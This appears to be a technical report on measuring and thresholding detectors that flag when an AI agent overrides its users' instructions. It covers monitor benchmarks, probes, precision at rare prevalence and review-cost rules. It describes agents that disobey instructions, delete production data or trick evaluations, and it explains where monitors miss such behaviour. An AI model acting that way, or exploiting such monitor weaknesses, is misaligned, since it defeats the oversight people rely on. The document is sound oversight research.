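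AlignmentCheck, a language-model monitor, transferred much better. It uses a published prompt to check whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request, and nobody had trained it on either benchmark. On AgentDojo, it had an AUROC of 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. But its built-in decision rule flagged 17.3% of benign sessions with Llama and 3.8% with Claude. At a prevalence of 2%, its precision would be 9.6% with Llama and 32.0% with Claude. At 0.1%, it would be 2.3% even with Claude.

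The Claude version's better result also did not hold across benchmarks. On AgentDrift, it flagged 31.3% of the negatives, about eight times its 3.8% rate on AgentDojo, and its precision at 2% prevalence was 5.4%. Some of the difference may come from AgentDrift's hard negatives. The AgentDojo rate is also uncertain because it is based on only about 15 alarms in 392 benign sessions, and some of those were Claude's refusals to answer, which the software counted as alarms.

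In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect incorrect tool calls. They trained the probes on some types of error, such as a wrong argument value, and tested them on others, such as an invented tool name. For many of the models, the AUROC on the new types stayed above 0.75, which suggests that a probe can learn something more general than the errors in its training set. But all the test cases were clean, single-turn calls, and Yeats and colleagues note that production use may be more complex. An AUROC of 0.75 is also far too low for detecting rare events. If the scores of correct and incorrect calls were normally distributed with equal variance, catching half of the errors at that AUROC would mean flagging 17% of the correct calls.

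### Overrides in tests may be easier to recognise

Recall can change too. Medical researchers call differences in a test's performance between patient groups the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity (recall) and higher specificity where the disease is rarer. One reason is that patients in specialist clinics tend to have more advanced disease, and healthy people in the general population tend to have fewer confusing symptoms.

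Conflict sets may contain more obvious cases than ordinary traffic does. In some of Balp-Straffon and colleagues' prompts, the user tells the model to ignore all previous instructions, which is a much clearer sign of conflict than a preference mentioned once at the start of a coding session. Kale and Vishwanath's results show how much a detector can depend on obvious signs. In new applications, a simple text classifier separated attacks in a conspicuous formatted block from their clean counterparts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. When they removed the formatting but kept the attacker's request, the AUROC fell to 0.75.

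When most alarms are false, precision falls almost in proportion to recall. If recall fell from 97% to 60% in the invented deployment and the false-positive rate stayed at 3%, precision would fall from 3.1% to 2.0%. The detector would also miss 40 overrides a day instead of 3.

### When a transferred probe scores well by accident

One way to avoid collecting rare overrides is to train a probe on a common kind of conflict and apply it to a rarer one. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, tested this with conflicts between a text and a model's memory. Fact-checking systems often ask a language model to split a passage into separate claims. Yen had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct do this with biographies of 176 well-known people, each with one wrong year, and checked whether the model copied the wrong year or replaced it with the one in its memory.

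The model rarely contradicted the passage in this way without being told to correct mistakes. When the prompt told it to, 4.3% of its claims did so. Under five other prompts, including one that told it to use only the passage, an automatic check flagged 0.2% to 0.5% of claims. Under the two prompts closest to normal use, the check flagged 13 claims, but Yen's inspection found only two real replacements, one under each prompt (the paper's abstract counts only one). Most positives for the probe experiment therefore came from the prompt that asked for corrections, so they are not instruction overrides because the model was following its instructions.

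Yen trained the probe on NQ-Swap, a standard dataset of questions whose accompanying text contradicts the known answer, and applied it to the biographies without retraining. The probe separated replaced claims from faithful ones with an AUROC of 0.94. In a stricter comparison of claims made under the same prompt, 108 with the original year and 62 with the altered one, the AUROC was 0.98. By the standards of most probe papers, these results would be strong evidence that the two kinds of conflict look alike inside the model.

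But random directions often scored just as well. Yen scored the same claims with 1,000 random directions in the space of hidden states. In the stricter comparison at the last layer, 95% of them had an AUROC between 0.09 and 0.91. A direction with an AUROC of 0.09 separates the two groups of claims as well as one with 0.91 if the sign of its scores is reversed. The groups probably differ in so many related ways that a random direction can separate them.

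After a correction for testing 21 layers, the trained probe beat the random directions only at the last layer. That result held for two of Yen's methods of drawing the directions but not for a third, which imitated how hidden states vary across the claims. The choice of layer also matters in practice, because the usual selection criteria, applied to Yen's original split of the training data, gave layer 20, where the AUROC in the stricter comparison was only 0.63.

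In another control, probes trained directly on the biographies scored at least 0.96 on every comparison, including one that only separated two versions of the text, so the task was easy for almost any trained probe. But the NQ-Swap probe scored only 0.70 at separating copied details from remembered ones where nothing contradicted the passage, which is some evidence that its last-layer result reflects more than the difference between copying and remembering. The experiment leaves open whether the probe detects conflict, and it shows that a high transfer score on a small test set should be compared with scores from random directions.

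### A test on ordinary traffic

The most direct way to measure an override detector's false-positive rate is to fix its threshold, run it on a large random sample of real turns, and have people read the turns it flags. They don't need to read the other turns to estimate this rate. A sample of 30,000 turns from the invented deployment contains about 30 overrides, so even if the detector missed all of them, counting them as ordinary turns would change the denominator by only 0.1%.

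The sample has to be large even if the detector raises no false alarms. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that a probe raised no false alarms on 1,489 benign responses from four models. By the rule of three, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.2%, or about 200 false alarms a day in the deployment, twice the number of overrides. The responses also came from benchmarks, and two of the models needed a threshold set on a representative sample of benign traffic.

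Counting false alarms separately for each type of negative shows which types produce them. The next table gives invented results for a detector that flagged 3% of the negatives in its conflict set. Each turn belongs to only one group.

| Type of turn without an override | Turns in sample | False alarms | False-positive rate | 95% interval | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict, familiar tools and length | 26,700 | 27 | 0.10% | 0.07–0.15% | 90 |
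| No conflict, new tools or a very long session | 3,000 | 90 | 3.0% | 2.4–3.7% | 300 |
| Conflict in which the model obeyed | 270 | 8 | 3.0% | 1.3–5.8% | 27 |
| All | 29,970 | 125 | 0.42% | 0.35–0.50% | 417 |

The error rate measured on the conflict set would have predicted 2,997 false alarms a day, but the detector raises 417. With a recall of 0.97, its precision is therefore 19% instead of 3.1%. Nearly three quarters of the false alarms come from the tenth of traffic with new tools or very long sessions, so adding such turns to the training data would help more than adding conflicts. The table also shows roughly how many extra alarms to expect if the operator introduced a new set of tools and that group doubled. The intervals treat turns as independent and would be wider if alarms clustered in a few sessions.

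Calculating the rates requires the number of turns in each group as well as the number of alarms, and sorting the turns into groups is the difficult part. A program can identify long sessions and new tools. Finding conflicts in which the model obeyed is harder, because someone has to establish that the model would otherwise have done something else. A judge could help, but if it wrongly placed 1% of the other turns in that group, it would add about 297 turns to the 270 real ones, so people would have to check its choices.

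Clean twins can help explain a detector's alarms. Suppose a detector that reads completed responses flags a script containing edge-case checks that the developer had forbidden. To make the clean twin, the researcher removes the prohibition from the prompt and keeps the script unchanged, then runs the detector again. The script no longer breaks an instruction, so an alarm would mean that the detector responds to the checks themselves. It would then raise false alarms whenever the model wrote edge-case checks that nobody had forbidden.

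Measuring recall requires a separate sample of natural overrides, which reviewers must find without relying only on the detector's alarms. If the detector flags 40 of 50 overrides found in a simple random sample of turns, its estimated recall is 80%, with an interval of 66% to 90%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, reviewers would have to read about 50,000 turns to find 50 overrides this way. The weighted sampling in the previous section can reduce that number.

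## Which performance figures show whether a detector is usable?

The most useful figures are a detector's recall and false-positive rate at a fixed threshold, measured on realistic turns, and the precision they imply for a range of plausible override rates. Papers more often report a single summary such as accuracy, F1 or AUROC, but a detector can score well on any of these and still raise mostly false alarms when overrides are rare.

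### What an AUROC of 0.95 means for alarms

AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, so working out the error rates at one threshold requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. Suppose the scores of overrides and of other turns both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same variance, and their means lie d standard deviations apart. The difference between the scores of a random override and a random other turn then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, so

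AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.95 requires d/√2 to be 1.645, so d is 2.33.

A threshold that flags 1% of ordinary turns lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean score. The overrides' mean score equals this threshold, so the detector catches half of them. With a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 1%, precision is about 34% if 1% of turns are overrides and 4.8% if 0.1% are. In the invented deployment, the detector would catch 50 overrides a day and raise 999 false alarms.

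The next table repeats the calculation for other thresholds. Each row gives one point on each of three precision–recall curves, which plot precision against recall as the threshold changes.

| False-positive rate | Recall | Precision, π = 50% | Precision, π = 1% | Precision, π = 0.1% | Alarms a day in the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 89% | 7.9% | 0.8% | 10,075 |
| 1% | 50% | 98% | 34% | 4.8% | 1,049 |
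| 0.1% | 22% | 99.6% | 69% | 18% | 122 |
| 0.01% | 8% | 99.9% | 89% | 45% | 18 |

On a balanced test set, the precision-recall curve stays near the top of the plot until recall is very high. At a prevalence of 0.1%, precision is already below 50% when the detector catches 8% of overrides. For half of its alarms to be real, the detector would have to miss about 93% of overrides.

The common summary figures differ widely for this detector. Accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and precision are calculated at the threshold with a 1% false-positive rate.

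| Figure | Question it answers | π = 50% | π = 1% | π = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What share of all turns does the detector classify correctly? | 0.75 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| Balanced accuracy | What is the average of recall and specificity? | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| F1 | What is the harmonic mean of precision and recall? | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| AUROC | How often does a random override score higher than a random other turn? | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
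| AUPRC | What is the average precision over all levels of recall? | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Precision | What share of alarms are real? | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1

Accuracy is an average of recall and specificity, weighted by how common each class is. When overrides are rare, accuracy is almost the same as specificity, so it rises from 0.75 to 0.99 in the table while precision falls sharply. Accuracy can also stay the same when precision changes. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example with 20 cases and a classifier whose recall and specificity are both 0.6. Its accuracy is 0.6 whether 10 or 5 of the cases are positive, but its precision falls from 0.6 to 0.33.

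Balanced accuracy gives recall and specificity equal weight at any prevalence. It therefore treats a percentage point of recall as equal to a percentage point of false-positive rate, although in the deployment a point of recall is one override a day and a point of false-positive rate is 999 false alarms a day. In the example, balanced accuracy is 0.88 at a false-positive rate of 10% and 0.75 at 1%. A team that used balanced accuracy to choose between these thresholds would pick the 10% rate and receive about 10,000 alarms a day, 85 of them real.

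F1 does include precision, so it falls as overrides become rarer. But a paper that calculates F1 on a balanced test set uses the precision from that set, which leads to the same bad choice of threshold. On a balanced set, F1 is higher at a false-positive rate of 10% (0.87) than at 1% (0.66). At a prevalence of 0.1%, the order reverses, and F1 is 0.02 at a false-positive rate of 10%, 0.09 at 1% and 0.20 at 0.1%.

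On balanced data, F1 is also high for a detector that flags everything. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.667. Two small models tested in *PreAct-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-0.6B without reasoning and Gemma3-4B, had this same F1 on average. The benchmark tests whether a monitor can tell from the early steps of a plan that it will end in an unethical act. GPT-5-mini wrote an ethical and an unethical version of each task, and the monitors saw only the steps before the first openly unethical one.

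*PreAct-Bench* also reports precision at an assumed prevalence of 8%, which often ranks models differently than F1 does. Gemma3-27B had the second-highest F1, 0.839, after GPT-5-mini, but its precision at 8% prevalence was only 35%. The F1 of gpt-oss-120b was 0.455, worse than flagging every plan, because it missed 62% of the unethical ones, but its precision at the same prevalence was 90%.

The paper concludes from F1 that reasoning makes models worse at this task. For Qwen3-8B, turning reasoning on lowered F1 from 0.727 to 0.627 and raised the miss rate from 32% to 45%, but it also raised precision at 8% from 45% to 83%. An operator with few reviewers might well prefer the version with reasoning. Reasoning had no such advantage for Qwen3-30B-A3B, where it nearly doubled the misses and left precision about the same.

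*PreAct-Bench* calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical plans and has a precision of at least 70% at 8% prevalence. None of the seven model versions in its main comparison met both conditions. Qwen3-30B-A3B without reasoning came closest, with a miss rate of 27% and a precision of 89%. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% but missed 31% of the unethical plans, although it met both conditions in the academic domain.

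The 8% is the approximate share of malicious requests in records of real chatbot conversations. The paper uses it only as the closest available proxy for the rate at which models misbehave. If misbehavior is much rarer, even GPT-5.4's perfect precision is uncertain. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms on roughly 1,000 ethical plans, so by the rule of three its false-positive rate could still be 0.3%. Its precision would then be 95% at a prevalence of 8%, but only 19% at 0.1%.

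### What AUROC and AUPRC measure

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write both areas in terms of the false-positive rate. Take each override in turn, set the threshold at its score, and record the false-positive rate there. AUROC is one minus the average of these rates:

AUROC = 1 − average of (false-positive rate)

An AUROC of 0.95 is not enough because, in the deployment, an average of 5% of ordinary turns, or about 5,000 a day, score higher than a given override. In the normal example, half of the overrides rank below more than 999 ordinary turns.

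For AUPRC, each false-positive rate is first divided by the share of all turns that the detector would flag at that threshold:

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (false-positive rate / share of turns flagged)

AUPRC is one minus the average share of alarms that are false, with the threshold set at each override's score in turn. This makes it the average precision at those scores. The calculation divides by the share of turns that score above the threshold, which is small when the threshold is high, so false positives with very high scores count for more.

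Suppose a detector ranks 100 turns by score, and the only two overrides are in 2nd and 51st place. AUROC is 0.745 and AUPRC is 0.270. Moving either override up one place raises AUROC to 0.750. But moving the first override to the top raises AUPRC to 0.520, while moving the second to 50th place leaves it at 0.270 after rounding. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, correcting any pair of neighbours in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount, whereas AUPRC rises more when the pair has higher scores.

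The chance level for AUPRC also depends on prevalence. If a detector's scores are random, its precision at every threshold equals the prevalence, and so does its AUPRC. The chance level is therefore 0.5 on a balanced test set and 0.001 in the deployment. The example detector's AUPRC of 0.13 at a prevalence of 0.1% is 130 times chance, while its AUPRC of 0.95 on a balanced set is less than twice chance.

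An AUPRC from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to performance on rare events. As the ELCD results showed, a detector with 95% recall can flag 35% of normal cases and still have a balanced AUPRC as high as 0.987. It can even rank two detectors the wrong way round. Let detector A be the one with normally distributed scores. Detector B recognises 60% of overrides perfectly, giving them higher scores than any other turn, and scores the remaining 40% at random. (A rule that catches only one kind of violation might behave like this.)

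| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| AUPRC, balanced test set | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| AUPRC, π = 0.1% | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 22% | 60% |
| Precision at that threshold, π = 0.1% | 18% | 38% |

Detector B is clearly better for reviewing a short list of alarms, but A scores higher on both AUROC and balanced AUPRC. Only AUPRC at the deployment's prevalence ranks the detectors in the same order as the last two rows. Metrics also disagree like this in practice. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compares methods for predicting missing connections in networks, where real connections are rare among all possible pairs. On imbalanced test sets, AUROC and AUPRC often ranked the methods quite differently, and the paper warns that balanced test sets may lead to wrong conclusions.

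### The dispute over AUROC and AUPRC

Saito and Rehmsmeier prefer precision–recall plots for imbalanced data. A ROC plot, which shows recall against the false-positive rate, looks the same at any prevalence. Readers tend to assume that a low false-positive rate means most alarms are correct, and a precision–recall plot prevents that mistake. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives similar advice.

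McDermott and colleagues reject the common belief that AUPRC is the better way to compare models whenever classes are imbalanced. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that contained this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only sources that did not contain it. They distinguish between performance curves, which help people understand how a model performs, and the areas under those curves, which people mostly use to pick the best model. A misleadingly high figure can still put models in the right order.

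They also show that AUPRC can favor groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation, 5% of cases were positive in one group and 1% in the other. Selecting changes by AUPRC mostly improved the ranking within the first group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it worsened the ranking within the second. Selecting by AUROC improved both. The effect was weaker in real datasets, where the groups' prevalences differed less. Override detection may have the same problem, because people whose projects have many strict rules probably see more overrides. A developer who chose detectors by AUPRC could end up with one that works well for these users and poorly for others.

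The strongest argument for AUROC is that one can compare it across test sets with different shares of positives. *On protocols and measures for the validation of supervised methods* demonstrates this by including every negative three times. For the same classifier, the ROC curve did not change, but the precision–recall curve became worse. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, also argue that critics have misread the difference between the two plots. But comparing AUROC across test sets is fair only if they contain the same kinds of negative, since Abbasi and colleagues' AUROC changed when they added different kinds.

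These positions mostly concern different tasks, so they conflict less than they appear to. AUROC suits researchers who are comparing probes across several conflict sets and don't yet know how anyone will use the probes. McDermott and colleagues recommend it for that purpose, and also when missing a case would be very harmful. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are a serious burden and fairness between groups isn't a concern, as is true for many review teams. An operator who already knows roughly how many alarms people can read needs neither measure, because both include thresholds that nobody would use.

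When overrides are rare, recall at a low false-positive rate is more informative than AUROC. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) omits AUROC and reports recall at false-positive limits chosen before the test. For telescope data in which false detections are especially harmful, two of the limits are 1% and 2%. Both would be too high for overrides at a prevalence of 0.1%, where a limit of 0.1% or 0.01% would be more useful.

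### Precision at a stated prevalence

A researcher who knows recall and the false-positive rate can use the precision formula to work out precision for any prevalence. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, express the same correction as a weight on each false positive. If the test set has a prevalence of π and the researcher wants the result for a prevalence of π₀, then

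calibrated precision = TP / (TP + w × FP), where w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. If the test set is balanced and π₀ is 0.1%, w is 999, so each false positive counts 999 times. For the imaginary test set in the first section, this gives 950/(950 + 49,950), the same 1.9% as the calculation with odds.

Calibrated average precision applies this weight at every threshold and takes the area under the resulting curve. It corrects AUPRC for the test set's class mix, so the example detector's balanced AUPRC of 0.95 becomes 0.13 at 0.1% prevalence. Siblini and colleagues got nearly identical results with a slower method, in which they repeatedly removed random cases from a fraud dataset until it had the desired prevalence. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a study of the internal workings of language models, applies the same weight to F1.

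The choice of π₀ affects how models rank as well as the size of the result. Siblini and colleagues compared how different performance figures ranked 30 models on each of about 600 datasets. When the classes were fairly balanced, even the least similar figures gave largely the same rankings. On the four datasets with fewer than 1% positives, the figures often ranked different models first, and calibrating to π₀ = 50% produced rankings closer to AUROC than to ordinary AUPRC. For a planned deployment, the researchers suggest setting π₀ to the lowest prevalence the operator expects.

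Calibration can't make up for a small test set. Suppose a detector catches 500 of 1,000 overrides and raises no false alarms on 1,000 ordinary turns. Its calibrated precision at a base rate of 0.1% is 100%, but one false alarm would lower it to 33%, and two would lower it to 20%. Calibrated average precision has the same weakness, because it depends heavily on the few ordinary turns with the highest scores.

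*HALLMARK* applies the precision formula to citation checkers at prevalences from 0.5% to 30%. Over that range, Claude Opus 4.7's precision rises from 2.9% to 71.6%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.6% to 35.7%. The four models compared rank in the same order at every prevalence, because the ranking depends only on the likelihood ratio. An operator who doesn't know the prevalence can therefore tell which detector is more precise, but not whether it is precise enough.

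Ranking detectors by F1 can give a quite different order from ranking them by precision at low prevalence. On *HALLMARK*'s main test set, where 54% of the entries are bad, DeepSeek-V3.2 has an F1 of 0.727 and Gemini 2.5 Pro has 0.627. Flagging every entry in that set would give an F1 of 0.70, only slightly below DeepSeek's. At a prevalence of 2%, however, Gemini's precision is 16.3% and DeepSeek's is 2.6%.

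A low false-positive rate alone doesn't make a detector usable. A program that only checks whether a citation's digital identifier exists had the lowest false-positive rate, 4.3%, but it caught just 22% of bad entries. If 2% of entries were bad, 9.4% of the entries it flagged would be bad. That is slightly below the 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, which flagged 15.4% of good entries but caught 91% of bad ones.

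### Reporting misses and false alarms separately

A single score can hide whether a detector misses misbehavior or raises false alarms. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore report the miss rate (one minus recall) and the false-alarm rate separately in *AutoMonitor-Bench*. They tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses, each with one misbehaving and one benign response to the same task. The misbehavior included insecure code, answers swayed by a misleading hint, and tricks to pass an evaluation without solving the problem. For the misleading hints, they kept only cases that the monitored model answered correctly without the hint, so ordinary mistakes would not count as misbehavior.

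Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). When Yang and colleagues prompted monitors to quote evidence for their verdicts, the monitors also missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms on the benign counterparts.

Their fine-tuning experiments show why both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are needed. After training on questions with misleading hints, Qwen3-4B missed at most 21% of the misbehavior in any category, and usually less than 10%, but it also flagged between 64% and 93% of benign responses. After training on insecure code, it missed almost no insecure code and had a false-alarm rate of 3% on that problem. However, its miss rate for tricks in coding evaluations rose from 49% to 86%.

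Even the best of these results would give a precision of only 3.2% at a prevalence of 0.1%. Precision may be higher on ordinary traffic, because each benign response in the test was a close counterpart of a misbehaving one. The monitors output only yes or no, not a score, so each has a single pair of error rates and no threshold to raise. An operator who wanted fewer alarms would have to change the prompt or the model.

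### What a report should contain

Operators differ in override prevalence, traffic and staffing, so a report should let them recalculate precision for their own situation. To do this, they need counts as well as percentages, because a recall of 80% could come from a test with 10 overrides or 1,000.

Researchers should choose the threshold using separate data before the test. Otherwise, they could place it just above the highest-scoring ordinary turn in the test set and report a false-positive rate of zero for any detector.

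Performance figures for a detector based on a language model also need the test date and the exact prompt. On the same *HALLMARK* test set, the false-positive rate of Claude Opus 4.7 was 7.2% in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, although the researchers used the same model name. In a smaller test with several models, rewording the prompt changed a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

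Cases that a detector leaves undecided can change the results just as much. *HALLMARK*'s own checking program gave no verdict on 14% of entries. If these count as good entries, its recall is 82% and its false-positive rate is 5.1%. If they count as flagged, the figures are 99% and 14.0%. Leaving them out gives 99% and 5.6%, which looks best but does not describe the whole test set. A report should therefore include the number of undecided cases and what happens to them in use.

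The template below uses the invented results from the previous section, in which reviewers checked the detector's alarms on 30,000 random turns and found 50 overrides in a separate random sample.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Unit scored | One turn, after the response is complete |
| Detector version | Model, prompt and test date |
| Class counts | 50 overrides and 29,970 turns without an override |
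| Kinds of negative | 26,700 ordinary turns (0.10% flagged), 3,000 with new tools or very long sessions (3.0%), 270 conflicts in which the model obeyed (3.0%) |
| Threshold | Fixed on earlier traffic, before the test |
| Undecided cases | None |
| Recall | 40 of 50, or 80% (95% interval 66–90%) |
| False-positive rate | 125 of 29,970, or 0.42% (95% interval 0.35–0.50%) |
| Precision over a range of π | 5% at π = 0.03%, 16% at 0.1%, 37% at 0.3%, 66% at 1% |
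| Alarms per 1,000 turns | 5.0 at π = 0.1%, of which 0.8 are real |
| Upper bound if there were no false alarms | 3 divided by the number of negatives. With none in 3,000, the false-positive rate could be 0.1%, and precision at π = 0.1% could be as low as 44% |

The range of prevalences should be wide, because the estimates from coding logs could be wrong by a factor of ten. Uncertainty in the error rates also affects precision. At a prevalence of 0.1%, precision would be 12% if recall and the false-positive rate were both at the unfavorable ends of their intervals, and 20% if both were at the favorable ends.

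## Where should the alarm threshold be set, given the cost of review?

An alarm is worth reviewing when the chance that it is real exceeds the cost of a review divided by the value of catching an override. If catching an override is worth a hundred times as much as a review costs, that chance only has to exceed 1%. The detector can then be worth running even if most of its alarms are false. If reviewers don't have time for every alarm that passes this test, they should read the highest-scoring ones.

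### The cost rule

Let c be the cost of a review, B the value of catching an override, and p the probability that a turn contains an override, given its score. A review costs c whatever the reviewer finds, and it brings in B with probability p. The expected gain is p × B − c, which is positive when

p > c / B

Suppose that in the invented deployment a review takes two minutes and costs $2, and catching an override saves $200. Reviewers should then read every turn where p, the probability of an override, is above 1%.

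Most detectors output a score instead of this probability, so the operator has to convert the rule. A probability of c/B corresponds to odds of c/(B − c), here 1 to 99. Posterior odds are prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so the rule becomes

likelihood ratio > c/(B − c) × (1 − π)/π

This likelihood ratio is how many times more common a single score is among overrides than among other turns. It has to exceed 999/99, or about 10.1, in the deployment, but only 1/99 on a balanced test set with the same costs.

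The rule is a case of cost-sensitive classification, which *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out for any table of costs. With two classes, the best threshold depends on a single number, so doubling both c and B doesn't change it. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. In a well-known German credit dataset, lending to a bad customer costs the bank 5, refusing a good one costs 1, and refusing a bad one costs nothing. The two refusals should cost the same, because they have the same effect on the bank's cash. An operator would make a similar mistake by counting $200 of harm for a missed override and another $200 of benefit for a caught one, which would double B.

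B can also differ between turns. An agent that deletes production data against instructions does more harm than one that adds unwanted comments. Elkan gives the example of credit card fraud, where the loss depends on the size of the transaction. The same rule still applies, using the value of B for each turn.

### Three thresholds in the running deployment

The next table compares thresholds for the detector with normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.95. One is set at a likelihood ratio of 1, which is best when the classes are balanced and both kinds of error cost the same. Another follows the cost rule, and the last gives reviewers at most 200 alarms a day.

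| Threshold | Likelihood ratio at the threshold | Alarms a day | Overrides caught | Precision | Net gain a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for balanced classes | 1 | 12,300 | 88 | 0.7% | −$7,100 |
| Cost rule | 10.1 | 1,600 | 57 | 3.5% | $8,100 |
| 200 reviews a day | 60 | 200 | 27 | 14% | $5,100 |

The balanced threshold catches the most overrides but loses money, because the reviews cost about $24,600 and the overrides it catches are worth $17,600. The cost rule gives the highest gain of any threshold for this detector, even though it misses 43 overrides a day and about 1,550 of its 1,600 alarms are false.

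Precision is an average over all alarms, whereas the cost rule concerns the least suspicious one. At the cost-rule threshold, 3.5% of all alarms are real, but an alarm that only just reaches the threshold has a 1% chance of being real. An operator who kept lowering the threshold until average precision fell to 1% would get about 8,200 alarms a day and gain nothing overall, because the losses from thousands of reviews that weren't worth doing would cancel out the gains from reviewing the most suspicious turns.

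### When reviewers can read only 200 alarms

Reading 1,600 alarms a day would take about 54 hours at two minutes each. If the team can read only 200, the threshold becomes the score that 0.2% of turns exceed. The operator can find it by sorting the scores of recent traffic, without labels or an estimate of π.

Reviewing the 200 highest-scoring turns at the end of each day keeps the workload constant, but reviewers see some problems hours late. A fixed threshold based on last week's scores raises alarms immediately, though the number of alarms varies from day to day. If B differs between turns, reviewers should rank turns by p × B instead of by score alone.

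The cost rule is still useful for deciding whether the budget is large enough. The least suspicious of the 200 alarms has about a 5.7% chance of being real, so reviewing it is worth about $11 and costs $2. The next few reviews would be worth nearly as much, which is an argument for adding reviewers. Reviews further down the list are worth less, and after about 1,600 the next review is worth no more than it costs.

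### If π or B is wrong by a factor of three

Suppose the operator sets the threshold for π = 0.1% and B = $200, but one of these figures is wrong. The table compares the gain from that threshold with the gain from the correct one. The last column shows what 200 reviews a day would catch.

| True value | Alarms and catches at the correct threshold | Gain at the correct threshold | Gain at the original threshold | Caught with 200 reviews |
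|---|---|---|---|---|
| π = 0.3% | 4,800 and 222 | $34,700 | $30,600 | 73 (precision 37%) |
| π = 0.033% | 440 and 13 | $1,700 | $600 | 9 or 10 (5%) |
| B = $600 | 4,700 and 74 | $35,000 | $30,800 | 27 (14%) |
| B = $67 | 450 and 38 | $1,600 | $600 | 27 (14%) |

The correct threshold depends almost entirely on the product of π and B, so an error in π moves it by almost exactly as much as the same proportional error in B. If the product is three times larger than the operator thought, the original threshold captures about 88% of the possible gain. If the product is three times smaller, it captures only a little more than a third, although the loss in dollars is smaller than in the first case.

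Larger errors are possible, since estimates of the prevalence π from coding logs could be wrong by a factor of ten. If π were actually 0.01%, keeping the original threshold would lose about $2,000 a day.

The budget of 200 reviews is less sensitive to the assumed values of π and B. Even the least suspicious alarm is worth reading in all four rows of the table, so the operator would read the same number of turns in each. Some of the 200 reviews would cost more than they bring in only if both π and B were a third of their assumed values.

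### Thresholds chosen on a balanced test set

Researchers often choose a threshold by maximising a performance figure on the test set, such as Youden's index (recall minus the false-positive rate) or balanced accuracy, which are both highest at the same threshold. Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance*, prove that, under mild conditions, an empirically chosen threshold on good probability estimates achieves the best possible balanced accuracy as the data grow. However, maximising balanced accuracy is the wrong goal for this deployment. For the example detector, balanced accuracy is highest at a likelihood ratio of 1, the threshold that loses $7,100 a day.

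Maximizing F1 gives a different threshold. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of alarms and overrides. An extra alarm that is real with probability p adds an average of 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. On a balanced set, the example detector's best F1 is 0.88, so the threshold that maximizes F1 is a probability of 0.44. In the deployment, the same score threshold would raise about 14,600 alarms and lose $11,200 a day.

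Calculating F1 at the deployment's prevalence doesn't solve the problem, because F1 doesn't account for the cost of a review or a missed override. The best F1 at that prevalence is 0.20, which puts the threshold at a probability of 10%. The detector would then raise 89 alarms and catch 19 overrides, for a gain of $3,700, less than half of what the cost rule achieves.

A better method is to choose weights for the two error rates. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for Gemini's cyberattack probes, they gave the miss rate a weight of 5 and the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50. Minimising the weighted sum puts the threshold at a likelihood ratio of 10, nearly the same as the cost rule gives for the invented deployment. If attacks made up 0.1% of prompts, these weights would imply that a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

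They had first given misses a weight of 1, which implies a likelihood ratio of 50. With those weights, the probe they selected flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%. They considered the miss rates too high and changed the weight. Setting a threshold this way requires a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and the weights at least make that judgement explicit.

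### Correcting probabilities for a new prior

A probe trained on balanced classes outputs probabilities that are correct, at best, for a population in which half the turns are overrides. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the formula for converting them. If the classifier outputs p after training with a prevalence of πₜ, the corrected probability for a prevalence of π is

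p′ = (π/πₜ) p / [(π/πₜ) p + ((1 − π)/(1 − πₜ)) (1 − p)]

With balanced training data, this means multiplying the odds by π/(1 − π). A probe output of 0.5 becomes a probability of 0.1% in the deployment, and the review threshold of 1% corresponds to an output of 0.91. The operator can therefore keep the probe unchanged and raise its threshold from 0.5 to 0.91.

Like the precision formula, this correction doesn't account for new tools or longer sessions.

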